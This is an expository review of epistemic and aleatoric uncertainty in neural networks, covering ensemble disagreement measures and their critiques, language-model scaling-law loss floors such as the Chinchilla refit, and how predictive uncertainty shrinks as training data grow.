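# How epistemic uncertainty in trained neural networks changes with data and model scale

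## What is epistemic uncertainty, and how is it measured in a neural network?

Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and more data or a better model could in principle remove it. Aleatoric uncertainty remains even for the best possible predictor, given the inputs available. For example, someone betting on a fair coin will never do better than 50%, however many tosses they have watched. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with a weather forecaster. If she is very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, her uncertainty about whether it will rain is aleatoric. If her best estimate is 20% but she has little data, her doubt about that estimate is epistemic.

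Machine learning borrowed the distinction from risk analysis and reliability engineering. Kendall and Gal (2017) applied it to deep networks for images in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* They described epistemic uncertainty as the kind that enough data removes, and argued that the large image datasets of the time had already removed most of it.

If that is right, epistemic uncertainty should shrink as datasets and networks grow. This is hard to check because researchers use the term for several quantities that need not change together. Sometimes they mean the error that a model could still remove. Often they mean the disagreement among models trained the same way, and sometimes the width of a distribution over a network's weights or predictions.

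### Loss, entropy and reducible error

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights or parameters. A classifier is a network that takes an input x, such as a photograph, and returns a probability for each possible output y. A language model is a classifier in which x is the text so far and y is the next token, which is a word or part of a word.

Training adjusts the weights to lower the cross-entropy loss. For a single example, the loss is −log q(y), where q(y) is the probability the network gave to the output that occurred. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A network that gave that output a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.693 nats, and one that gave it 0.01 has a loss of 4.6 nats.

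The entropy of a distribution, H(q) = −Σ q(y) log q(y), measures how evenly the probability is spread. It is zero when one output has all the probability, and for two outputs it peaks at 0.693 nats when both are equally likely. The entropy of a network's output distribution is called predictive entropy. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y)/q(y)], is the extra loss from predicting q when outcomes follow p. It is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p.

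Together these split the expected loss at any input whose true distribution is p:

expected loss = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) starts from this identity. Averaged over inputs, H(p) is the irreducible loss, which no model can get below, and the KL term is the reducible loss, or reducible error. The reducible loss is epistemic uncertainty in the most literal sense, since it measures how far the model's probabilities are from the best ones available.

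In practice, p is unknown. An ordinary dataset records one label per input, and one label gives very little information about a distribution. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) estimates p using image collections that many people had labelled. In CIFAR-10H, for instance, each of 10,000 small photographs has about fifty human labels, and the share of annotators who chose each class serves as the estimate of p. This method doesn't work for running text, where most long contexts occur only once. Most research therefore relies on substitute measures that need only the models.

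### A calibrated model can be ignorant

Predictive entropy is the obvious substitute if the model is calibrated, meaning its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Full calibration is a strict version, which requires that among all inputs given exactly the prediction q, outcomes occur with the frequencies in q. For example, if a fully calibrated language model gives a token 70% probability, that token comes next in 70% of the contexts where the model predicts the same distribution. A fully calibrated model's average loss equals its average predictive entropy.

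A calibrated model's average predictive entropy equals its average loss, but it doesn't show how much of that loss could be removed. For example, a forecaster in a town where it rains on 30% of days could predict a 30% chance of rain every morning. She would be perfectly calibrated, and her predictive entropy and average loss would both be 0.611 nats. If a falling barometer is always followed by rain and a rising one never is, the irreducible loss is zero, and all 0.611 nats come from ignorance that she could remove by checking the barometer. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues use the language-model equivalent, a predictor that ignores the context and always returns the overall frequency of each token.

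Their general formula for a calibrated model is

mean predictive entropy = H(Y | X) + I(Y; X | q)

Here H(Y | X) is the irreducible loss again. The other term is a mutual information, the average drop in the entropy of one variable on learning another. In this case it is the information that the input carries about the output beyond what the prediction already contains. The barometer was worth 0.611 nats of it. Predictive entropy gives the sum and leaves the parts unknown. (For an uncalibrated model the reducible loss also includes a calibration error. In pretrained language models that part seems small: across 45 public checkpoints, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues could improve the log loss by less than 0.34% through recalibration.)

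### Distributions over networks

Bayesian methods try to represent ignorance by replacing the single network with a distribution over networks. They start with a prior p(W) over the weights W. Bayes' rule then combines the prior with training data D to give the posterior, p(W | D) = p(D | W) p(W) / p(D), which is high for weights that are plausible given the data. To predict, these methods average the networks' outputs, weighted by posterior probability. Each setting of the weights gives its own probabilities at an input x, so the posterior also yields a distribution over predictions, which *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) calls a second-order distribution.

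On this view, epistemic uncertainty is higher when the posterior is less concentrated, and a learner that commits to one predictive distribution (a precise credence) has zero epistemic uncertainty, as *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) notes. This is true even if that distribution is badly wrong.

A posterior can be very wide over a network's weights but very narrow over its predictions, so it matters which width one means. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that one typically cannot work back from predictions to weights. For example, swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the weights but leaves the function the same.

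Computing p(D) would require a sum over every possible setting of the weights, which is hopeless for a real network. Researchers approximate, and Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, use versions of all the common methods:

- Monte Carlo dropout switches off random units during training and goes on doing so at test time. Each pass with a fresh random mask gives one sample.
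- The Laplace approximation takes an ordinary trained network and puts a Gaussian around its weights, with a width that follows from the curvature of the log posterior at that point. Samples come from the Gaussian.
- Variational inference picks a simple family of distributions, often Gaussians, searches for the one closest to the posterior in KL divergence, and samples from that.
- Hamiltonian Monte Carlo moves through weight space along paths steered by the gradient of the log posterior, and keeps some of the weights it passes. In the long run these are samples from the posterior itself, at a high price in computation.
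- A deep ensemble is several networks trained separately on the same task, usually from different random seeds. It lacks a fully Bayesian interpretation, but people treat the members as if they were samples. The cost of training usually keeps it to between five and ten members.

Some networks instead output a second-order distribution directly, typically a Dirichlet, with no sampling over weights at all.

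### Disagreement, with numbers

Whichever method one picks, the usual result is a handful of predictions for the same input. The standard way to turn them into a score is

disagreement = H(mean prediction) − mean of H(member)

In *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, Kirsch (2024) describes disagreement among ensemble members as the mutual information between the output and the index of the ensemble member. This equals the average KL divergence from each member's prediction to the mean prediction, so it is zero exactly when all the members agree. In the common reading, the entropy of the mean prediction is the total uncertainty, the average entropy of the members' predictions is the aleatoric part, and the disagreement is the epistemic part.

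An example with two classes and two ensemble members is enough to show how the score behaves and where it fails. All values are in nats, and those in the last column are calculated assuming a true distribution of (0.5, 0.5).

| Members' predictions | Entropy of the mean | Mean entropy of members | Disagreement | Reducible error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 | 0 |
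| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.99, 0.01) and (0.99, 0.01) | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 | 1.61 |

The opposed members and the undecided ones have the same mean, (0.5, 0.5), and so the same total entropy. Disagreement is useful because it distinguishes the two cases, which predictive entropy cannot do. The two members at (0.99, 0.01) are worrying because their prediction is off by 1.61 nats, more than twice the loss from predicting (0.5, 0.5). Yet their entropy is low, their disagreement is zero, and nothing computed from the models alone reveals the error. Disagreement measures the members' average distance from their mean, so it misses this error, which they share entirely.

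Ravanbakhsh and colleagues describe the usual cause of shared error in an ensemble. If every member has the same architecture, and that architecture is too small to represent the true function, all the members fall short of it together. If the members are calibrated, this shortfall raises their average entropy, so it is counted as "aleatoric" uncertainty.

For a Bayesian predictor, Paplhám and colleagues explain, disagreement measured by mutual information exactly equals the expected reducible error, or regret. Regret is the excess loss over the best predictor, and the expectation is over the posterior. For example, suppose one of the two opposed members is the truth, with even odds on which. If the truth is (0.9, 0.1), the mean prediction has a reducible error of KL((0.9, 0.1)‖(0.5, 0.5)) = 0.368, and by symmetry the error is the same if the other member is the truth. The expected reducible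 error is therefore 0.368, which equals the members' disagreement. Disagreement is thus an estimate of the predictor's own reducible error, and it is accurate on average when the truth is among the candidates and their weights are correct.

Training an ensemble from different random seeds does not guarantee that its members will disagree as posterior samples would. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) tests this with the same numbers. A hidden fair bit decides whether labels in an unsampled region are positive 10% or 90% of the time, and the available data contain no information about the bit. The true epistemic term is 0.368 nats. In an ensemble of posterior samples, about half the members would predict 0.9 and half 0.1. Young instead trained ensembles of eight small networks to predict well on average over the bit. The best such prediction is (0.5, 0.5), so every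 member converged on it. Disagreement fell from 0.231 nats early in training to 0.00035 after three thousand times as much training, while the true value stayed the same. In the table, this is a move from the top row to the middle one.

That result concerns predictors trained across many versions of a problem. For networks trained once on a single dataset, Young analyzes a linear model with more weights than data points. In this model, the variance of the ensemble's predictions at a new input is proportional to α², where α is the scale of the random starting weights. Doubling α would therefore double the apparent standard deviation without changing what is known about the problem.

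### Objections to the aleatoric–epistemic split

Young's construction also shows a conflict between the textbook definition of epistemic uncertainty and the textbook measure of it. In the noiseless form, the hidden bit determines the label, so mutual information classifies all 0.693 nats of uncertainty as epistemic. More data of the same kind never reduces this uncertainty, but a single observation from the unsampled region removes all of it. Young concludes that "reducible" is meaningless until one specifies which data would reduce the uncertainty. Defenders of the definition can reply that they always meant reducible by some possible data, and most of them probably did. But a study that plots uncertainty against dataset size adds more of the same data, so a flat curve does not show that the remaining uncertainty is due to chance.

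Wimmer and colleagues object to using mutual information as the measure of epistemic uncertainty. If someone knows nothing about a coin, their belief is usually represented by a uniform distribution over its probability of heads. One would expect all of their uncertainty to count as epistemic, but under mutual information only 0.28 bits (0.19 nats) are epistemic and 0.72 bits (0.50 nats) are aleatoric. Mutual information reaches its maximum of one bit when someone is certain that the coin has either two heads or two tails, even though that person knows a good deal about the coin. They argue that it measures conflict between hypotheses more than ignorance.

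They also doubt that total uncertainty is the sum of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. At the start of learning, total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum. If both are measured on the same scale and the parts must sum to the total, aleatoric uncertainty has to be zero, even when the data are noisy. The formula avoids this only because its "aleatoric" term is an average over the learner's current beliefs, which makes the term wrong when those beliefs are wrong. In experiments on the image sets MNIST and CIFAR-10, the aleatoric estimate should have stayed constant or risen slightly as the training data grew from 1% to 100% of the set. In three of four cases it started high and fell. When they shrank the images to 3×3 pixels, accuracy collapsed, but the epistemic estimate mostly stayed flat and very low.

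*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) instead splits the variance for each label into two parts. The aleatoric part is the average of p(1 − p) over members, and the epistemic part is the variance of p across members. For the opposed members, these are 0.09 and 0.16, which sum to 0.25. This formula avoids the axiomatic objections, but it still gives zero epistemic uncertainty when both members predict (0.99, 0.01). Any measure based only on differences between members has the same limitation, because these two members agree.

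Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, found that aleatoric and epistemic estimates are strongly correlated in practice. They tested nineteen methods on two sets of labelled photographs, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. For the twelve methods that yield both estimates, the rank correlation between the two was between 0.78 and 0.99 on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are also rarer in the training set, but they calculate that this would produce a correlation of at most 0.45 on ImageNet. They conclude that the two estimates capture the same thing.

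Paplhám and colleagues answer that the true quantities may be as strongly correlated as the estimates. They computed both using CIFAR-10H, which has fifty labels per image, and found a correlation of 0.87. If a network errs mostly on ambiguous images, even perfect estimates of the two will be correlated. This is a good answer for CIFAR-10 but a weaker one for ImageNet, where nobody has comparable ground truth for the epistemic part. It also doesn't account for the methods' results on two smaller datasets, where total error and reducible error rank the images differently. On those datasets, the best combination of a method's two estimates came only 4% and 9% closer to the ideal than its best single estimate, in the median over methods.

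Bickford Smith and colleagues think the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" cause confusion because researchers use them interchangeably for several quantities: the entropy of the weights, the information gained from one more observation, the fall in predictive entropy after infinite data, the noise in the data, and the accuracy of the model. They treat mutual information as an estimator of the fall in predictive entropy after infinite data, and often a poor one. Even in toy models with exact Bayesian updating, which are certain to converge on the truth eventually, the estimate was far off at small sample sizes because a model that has seen little data simulates future data badly.

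### What the scores are still good for

None of the critics recommends abandoning the measures. Rosso and colleagues concede the objections but keep the measures as diagnostics. Kirsch defends mutual information more firmly, as a direct estimate of how much further data would help. That defense holds only if training responds to new data in a roughly Bayesian way, which it does not in Young's ensembles.

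Epistemic uncertainty estimates work fairly well in practice when they are used only to rank inputs. Mucsányi and colleagues let each method decline the inputs with the highest uncertainty. Accuracy averaged over all refusal rates was above 0.91 for every method but one, compared with 0.785 for a plain network that answers everything. But the plain network's own confidence worked about as well as the more elaborate methods, so little of the improvement comes from measuring epistemic uncertainty in particular. There is better evidence that measuring it helps in active learning, where a system chooses which inputs people should label next. Bickford Smith and colleagues show that mutual information works better than predictive entropy for this task, in set-ups where it was the worse estimator of long-run reducible uncertainty. They attribute this to mutual information more closely tracking short-run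 information about the weights, which is what matters when choosing the next label.

An uncertainty score that works well for one task can work poorly for another. Paplhám and colleagues ranked fourteen methods on CIFAR-10H by how well they pick out inputs with high reducible error, and again by how well they detect images of a kind absent from training. The two rankings were nearly unrelated, with a correlation of 0.18 when the unfamiliar images resembled the training images and 0.04 when they were very different. Even using the true reducible error, the score a perfect estimator would give, to choose which images to label worked about as well as choosing at random, or worse, on most of their datasets.

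## How much of a model's loss could more data or more parameters remove?

Finding the reducible error at a single input requires the true probabilities at that input. The average over many inputs is easier to estimate, because we can measure a model's average loss on text it was not trained on, and only the irreducible loss is unknown. Subtracting the irreducible loss from the measured loss gives how much the model could still improve.

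The split of the expected loss into H(p) and KL(p‖q) comes from adding and subtracting Σ p(y) log p(y):

−Σ p log q = −Σ p log p + Σ p log(p/q) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

For example, if the true chance of rain is 70% and the forecast is 50%, the expected loss is 0.693 nats. Of this, 0.611 is the entropy of the weather and 0.082 is the extra loss from forecasting 50% instead of 70%.

For a fully calibrated model, the average KL term also equals I(Y; X | q), the information about the outcome Y that the input X adds to the prediction q. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues show this by grouping the inputs that receive the same prediction. Outcomes in each group follow q, so the group's average loss is H(q). Averaging over the groups gives H(Y | q), the uncertainty about the outcome given only the prediction. Subtracting the irreducible loss H(Y | X), the uncertainty given the whole input, leaves the reducible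 loss. This difference is I(Y; X | q) by definition, because q is a function of X.

Nobody can compute H(Y | X) for natural text, so researchers train models of many sizes and estimate the value that the loss seems to approach.

### A power law with a constant

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI began this line of work in 2020 with *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Their main graphs, which Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* reproduces, show test loss falling as a power law in computing power, dataset size and parameter count, with small exponents. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) gives the joint formula, in this report's notation, as L = (A/P^(α/β) + B/n)^β. This formula may fit well over the range of the experiments, but it has no constant term. It therefore implies that unlimited parameters and data would reduce the loss to zero, as if every next word of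 a novel were predictable.

Later that year, *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* by Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues covered images, video and other data. It added a constant, called the irreducible loss, and related it to the entropy of the dataset. According to a comment on the LessWrong post *a quick note on ai scaling asymptotes*, they also found that when they fine-tuned generative models as classifiers, performance kept improving as the generative loss approached the constant. Small reductions in loss near the constant can therefore still matter.

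The version now in general use comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

L = E + A/P^α + B/n^β

They trained over 400 models, the largest with 16 billion parameters, and fitted the five constants to the final losses. E is the minimum loss, which they said should correspond to the "entropy of natural text". A/P^α is the extra loss of a perfectly trained transformer (the standard architecture for language models) with only P parameters. B/n^β is the extra loss from training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample. When a model sees each token once, more data also means more steps, so this term doesn't separate the effects of the two.

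Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended putting most extra computing power into parameters. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes their mistake to extrapolating from the early part of training runs. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their own recommendation by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed Gopher, a model four times its size trained with the same amount of computation.

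With the constants printed in the paper, the formula gives for Chinchilla:

- parameter term: 406.4 / (7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 = 0.083 nats
- data term: 410.7 / (1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 = 0.163 nats
- total loss: 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94 nats

Under this fit, about 0.25 nats, or 13% of the loss, is reducible, and two-thirds of that is due to limited data. Cutting the data term to a tenth of its value would take about 3,700 times as many tokens, and doing the same to the parameter term would take about 870 times as many parameters.

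### The floor moves when the fit changes

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) redid the fit in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They didn't have the original data, so they recovered 245 of the runs from the positions and colors of points in a published graph, and left out five outliers. They found that the original paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 15% at Chinchilla's scale. The original fitting program had also stopped before reaching the best solution, as the original team confirmed.

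The early stop also made the original error bars far too narrow. The paper gave an 80% interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that sets the best model size, and Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that an interval that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) re-extracted the data from the same graph and found an interval more than forty times as wide.

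These are the results for a model of Chinchilla's size, in nats per token:

| Fit | Floor | Parameter term | Data term | Reducible loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, as printed | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 0.25 | 1.94 |
| Original, unrounded | 1.693 | 0.085 | 0.142 | 0.23 | 1.92 |
| Re-fit | 1.817 | 0.082 | 0.075 | 0.16 | 1.97 |

The total loss hardly changes between the unrounded original fit and the re-fit, but the reducible loss falls by almost a third. The advice also changes, because data is no longer the main shortage. The re-fit's estimate of the loss floor has a standard error of 0.03 nats, about a fifth of the reducible loss, assuming the formula is right.

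The floor is hard to determine because fits with different floors can predict nearly the same loss for smaller models. For a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens, well inside the range of the experiments, the unrounded original and the re-fit both predict a loss of 2.53 nats, but the reducible part is 0.84 nats under the original and 0.71 under the re-fit. The re-fit has a higher floor and a steeper data exponent (0.366 against 0.285), and these two differences nearly cancel over a limited range.

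Mlodozeniec and Frei studied this trade-off on four real series of increasingly large models. For each series, they ran the standard fitting procedure and then searched for other constants that matched the data at least as well. When extrapolated to 300 times the computation of the largest training run, these alternatives differed by a factor of between 14 and 146 in the computation needed to reach a given loss. Poor optimization explains some of this difference, since the standard fits were between 2% and 180% worse than the best possible. But on synthetic data, two fits within 1% of the optimum still differed by a factor of 75. Fits that differ this much at 300 times the computation are unlikely to give the same limit.

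One of the four series was Delphi, a set of language models from the Marin team. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, the team registered a forecast of the largest model's final loss in advance, using 300 times less computation than the run, and came within 0.2%. That is much more accurate than one might expect from *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), which found that the Chinchilla formula predicts worse as the gap in computation grows. But the forecast tests only the total loss, and two formulas can agree on the total while differing on how much of it is reducible, as they do for the 1-billion-parameter model.

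### Is the floor aleatoric uncertainty?

Even an exact value of E would apply only to one prediction task, because E changes with the text, the tokens and the context. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the same law to C4, a collection of web pages, and its constants give a floor of 1.87 nats, compared with 1.69 or 1.82 for the original corpus. Some of this difference may arise because the fit forced the two exponents to be equal.

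Loss per token depends on token length, because a longer token contains more text to predict. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues therefore measure loss per byte. Their central estimate of the floor on recent web text is 0.317 nats per byte. In their sample, this same floor equals 1.49 nats per token for Pythia, an older family of open models, and 1.56 for Delphi, whose tokens are slightly longer.

The loss floor also depends on context length, because it is the entropy of the output given the input, H(Y | X). Extra context can lower this entropy but never raise it. For example, if a character's name last appeared 5,000 tokens back, a model that reads 2,000 tokens may have to guess it, while one that reads 10,000 may predict it with near certainty. Some of a short-context model's "irreducible" loss therefore comes from missing information that a longer input would supply.

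Ravanbakhsh and colleagues allow a wide range for the floor, from 0.260 to 0.334 nats per byte. The largest Pythia model, with 12 billion parameters, has a loss of about 0.49 on this text, so its reducible loss could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.23 nats per byte, or between a third and nearly half of the total. This share is much larger than the 8% to 13% for Chinchilla, partly because Pythia is smaller and the test text is newer than its training data. The choice of floor also has a large effect on the comparison. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues go on to split the reducible loss into a part that ensembles reveal and a part that they miss.

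The constant fitted as the limit of a scaling curve may be higher than the data's true entropy. The curve describes one kind of network trained in one way. If such networks would miss some pattern in the data at any scale, the constant includes the extra loss from missing it. Language-model losses alone cannot rule this out, because nobody knows the true probabilities.

### Image worlds with known probabilities

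In *Beyond the Loss Curve*, Khorasani, Chen and colleagues (2026) built artificial datasets in which the true probabilities are known. They used normalizing flows, networks that convert images into Gaussian noise by reversible steps. Running a flow backwards turns noise into new images, and running it forwards gives the exact probability density p(x | y) of any image x for the class y on which the flow was trained.

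They trained flows on AFHQ, a set of about 15,000 photographs of cats, dogs and wild animals, and on ImageNet at 64×64 pixels with its 1,000 classes. They then froze the flows and generated labelled images from them. With all classes equally likely, Bayes' rule gives the true class probabilities for each image:

p(y | x) = p(x | y) / Σ p(x | y′)

Finally, they trained ordinary classifiers on between 100 and 10,000 of these images, or up to 45,000 for ImageNet, and directly computed their average KL divergence from the true probabilities. The loss floor was 0.012 nats for AFHQ, where the best possible classifier misclassifies 0.23% of images, and 0.10 nats for ImageNet, where it misclassifies 4.03%.

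They report that the reducible error follows a power law, n^−α, with these exponents:

| Architecture | AFHQ | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.039 ± 0.007 | 0.019 ± 0.006 |
| ViT-Base | 0.032 ± 0.010 | 0.018 ± 0.004 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.030 ± 0.008 | 0.003 ± 0.003 |
| Swin | 0.030 ± 0.005 | 0.027 ± 0.010 |
| MobileNetV3 | 0.135 ± 0.025 | rises, then falls |

Most of these exponents are very small. With an exponent of 0.03, ten times as much data removes only 7% of the reducible error. ConvNeXt's exponent on ImageNet is indistinguishable from zero.

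A separate comparison on AFHQ had very different results. The reducible error of ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, fell from 0.160 nats with 100 images to 0.033 with 10,000 and 0.026 with 40,000. The reducible error of a vision transformer (ViT) fell from 0.131 to 0.117 with 10,000 images and was no lower with 40,000. Khorasani and colleagues conclude that ResNets follow a clean power law, while ViTs stop improving unless they are pretrained on other images.

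The ResNet-18 numbers imply an exponent of ln(0.160/0.026) / ln(400) = 0.30, nearly eight times the 0.039 reported for ResNet-50. With the ResNet-50 exponent, the error would have fallen only to 0.127. The two networks differ in depth but belong to the same family, and depth alone seems unlikely to explain the gap. The exponents also don't show the contrast between architectures, since ResNet-50 and the supposedly stalled ViT have the same exponent within the error bars.

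The paper's main claim is that reducible error keeps shrinking after total loss has leveled off, because the floor dominates the total in large datasets. Its own figures for AFHQ don't fit this. At 40,000 images, ResNet-18's reducible error is 0.026 nats, more than twice the floor of 0.012. With an exponent of 0.30, the two would become equal at around half a million images. Total loss is the reducible error plus a constant, so both fall by the same amount, and the total can look flat only in percentage terms. The paper also states that ResNet and ViT end with similar total loss, but adding the floor to each model's reducible error gives 0.038 nats for ResNet and 0.129 for ViT.

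The AFHQ floor is doubtful. The paper's figure for the mutual information between image and class is 1.577 bits. The maximum for three classes is 1.585 bits, so the floor can be at most 0.006 nats, half the stated value. The AFHQ probabilities also used a "smoothing temperature" of 500, according to an appendix. A temperature normally flattens a distribution by dividing its log-probabilities, and Bayes' rule contains no such step, so the floor probably depends in part on this setting. The ImageNet probabilities used a temperature of 1, which leaves them unchanged.

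Their comparison of distribution shifts is similarly flawed, because the two shifts were not matched in size. They report that noise in the training images lowered accuracy by 20 points, while skewed class proportions with a comparable KL divergence lowered it by less than 0.3 points. But in the appendix they compute that divergence from the class proportions alone, so adding noise leaves it near zero.

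Despite these doubts, the gap in the ViT result is large enough to show that a model's loss can level off well above the entropy of the data. The ViT's total loss was 0.129 nats with both 10,000 and 40,000 images. The stated entropy is less than a tenth of that, and ResNet-18 got much closer to it using the same kind of images, but someone who saw only the ViT's total loss might well mistake it for the entropy. Language models provide better evidence about where their floor lies than a ViT trained from scratch on 40,000 images, since their losses have kept falling smoothly over a far wider range of scale. The floor in their scaling laws is best read as a rough upper estimate of the aleatoric uncertainty, because the fit can also put the floor too low.

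## Does uncertainty shrink as training data grow?

In Bayesian linear regression, the epistemic part of the predictive variance falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. Neural networks do not meet the conditions for this result, so researchers have to measure how their uncertainty changes with data. In the broadest study, Rosso and colleagues found that disagreement usually falls as data grow, but at rates that depend on the training and sampling methods.

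### The 1/n rule

Suppose that y = θx + ε, where θ is an unknown slope and ε is Gaussian noise with a known variance σ². The prior for θ is a Gaussian with mean zero and variance τ². By Bayes' rule, the posterior is proportional to the prior times a factor exp[−(yᵢ − θxᵢ)²/(2σ²)] for each training example. As a function of θ, each factor is a Gaussian with precision xᵢ²/σ², where precision means one divided by the variance. Multiplying Gaussians adds their precisions, so

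1/Var(θ | D) = 1/τ² + Σ xᵢ²/σ² = 1/τ² + ns²/σ²

where s² is the average of xᵢ². The variance of a prediction at a new input x is the noise variance plus x² times the variance of the slope:

Var(y | x, D) = σ² + x²/(1/τ² + ns²/σ²) ≈ σ² + σ²x²/(ns²)

The first term is aleatoric and stays the same however much data arrive. The second is epistemic, and the prior hardly affects it once n is large. If σ, τ, s and x all equal 1, the epistemic term is exactly 1/(n + 1):

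| n | Noise variance | Parameter variance | Its standard deviation | Mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.0099 | 0.0995 | 0.0049 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0100 | 0.00005 |

The last column gives the score researchers use for disagreement, which here equals ½ ln(1 + parameter variance/noise variance). It also falls as 1/n.

Rosso and colleagues derive the same result for a linear model with P parameters. Averaged over inputs like the training inputs, their formula for the mutual information comes to P/(2n), which makes sense only when n is much larger than P. ResNet-18, with its 11.7 million parameters, shows how badly it fails otherwise. With the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the formula gives 117 nats, although the entropy of a prediction over ten classes cannot exceed 2.3. (Singular learning theory, which covers models whose data cannot pin down every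 weight, replaces P/2 with a smaller constant.)

The rule also requires training inputs that carry information about every parameter. If every xᵢ were zero, s² would be zero, and the uncertainty about the slope would stay at τ² no matter how many examples were added. The parameters must also be identifiable, meaning that different values give different predictions. If the slope were a sum a + b, the data would determine the sum but not a and b separately.

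### The posterior also narrows when the model is wrong

The derivation assumes that some value of θ is correct, but the posterior can narrow at the same rate even when none is. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues cite a 2012 theorem by Kleijn and van der Vaart that, under suitable conditions, the posterior concentrates around the best predictor the model allows and its variance shrinks as 1/n.

For example, suppose the truth is y = x² plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, with x spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a statistician fits a straight line through the origin. The best slope is 0.75, so at x = 1 the line predicts 0.75 when the true mean is 1, an error of 0.25. With 100 examples, uncertainty about the slope gives the prediction a standard deviation of 0.017, and the error is 14 times as large. With 10,000 examples, the standard deviation is 0.0017, and the error is 144 times as large.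 The same increase in data reduces the mutual information at that point from 0.015 to 0.00015 nats, while the reducible error stays at about 3 nats.

More data therefore makes this statistician more certain of a wrong answer. The error is epistemic, since a better model would remove it, but the posterior doesn't reflect it because every candidate model is a straight line.

### Power laws in image classifiers

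Rosso and colleagues first tested a case where uncertainty should shrink as 1/n. They trained a network with 50 hidden units on "two moons", a toy problem of separating two interlocking crescents of points. They then replaced the network with its linear approximation around the trained weights and applied the Laplace method. For training sets of 5 to 500 points, the variance of the network's raw outputs (its logits) approached the 1/n line whatever the strength of the prior. This was expected because a linearized network is a linear model.

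Their derivation also shows that disagreement can be small even when the weights are uncertain. In a two-class problem, the variance of the predicted probability π is roughly [π(1 − π)]² times the variance of the logit. For the same logit variance, it is about 640 times smaller at π = 0.99 than at π = 0.5. Networks often grow more confident as they train on more data, and this alone reduces their disagreement, whether or not the confidence is justified.

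For full-sized networks, they averaged each uncertainty score over a fixed test set and plotted it against n with both axes logarithmic. A power law n^γ then appears as a straight line with slope γ, and the 1/n rule corresponds to γ = −1. The main experiments were:

- ResNets with Monte Carlo dropout on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (the same kind of small photographs, sorted into 10 or 100 classes), trained on 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the images, with ten repeats.
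- Deep ensembles of five or ten networks on both datasets.
- Monte Carlo sampling of the weights in the first layer or first two layers of a ResNet-18, with the other layers fixed at pretrained values.
- ResNets and vision transformers on ImageNet-32, a version of ImageNet with images of 32×32 pixels and up to 1.2 million training examples.

They report power laws for all these methods, and also for CIFAR-10 networks tested on blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted photographs. Disagreement fell fastest in deep ensembles, according to a poster by Rosso and colleagues, and generally fell more slowly than the estimated aleatoric uncertainty.

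Deep networks have no single exponent to compare with −1. The linearized toy network's exponent approaches −1 and a fine-tuned language model's is about 0, while elsewhere the exponents vary unpredictably with design choices, as Rosso and colleagues say. Cutting disagreement to a tenth takes 10 times as much data if the exponent γ is −1, 100 times as much if it is −0.5, and 100,000 times as much if it is −0.2.

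The CIFAR experiments are also weak evidence for power laws in particular, because n varies only by a factor of four. If disagreement halves over that range, a power law with γ = −0.5, which falls toward zero, fits the data, but so does a curve that falls as 1/n toward a floor at a third of its starting value. The two curves differ by at most 6% at the four subset sizes. At 100 times the smallest subset size, the power law predicts 10% of the starting disagreement and the other curve predicts 34%.

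### Two tests outside image classification

Rosso and colleagues tested a much wider range of training set sizes on two moons, from 100 to 1 million points. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on a network with two hidden layers of 32 units. Disagreement followed a power law across this range, and a line fitted to training sets of up to a few thousand points predicted the result at a million. Estimated aleatoric uncertainty leveled off, as it should when the classes overlap.

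This is the paper's best evidence that one can extrapolate uncertainty, but it comes from an easy case. The network has about 1,200 parameters, so over most of the range of dataset sizes it had more training examples than parameters, sometimes hundreds of times more. The image classifiers had far more parameters than training images.

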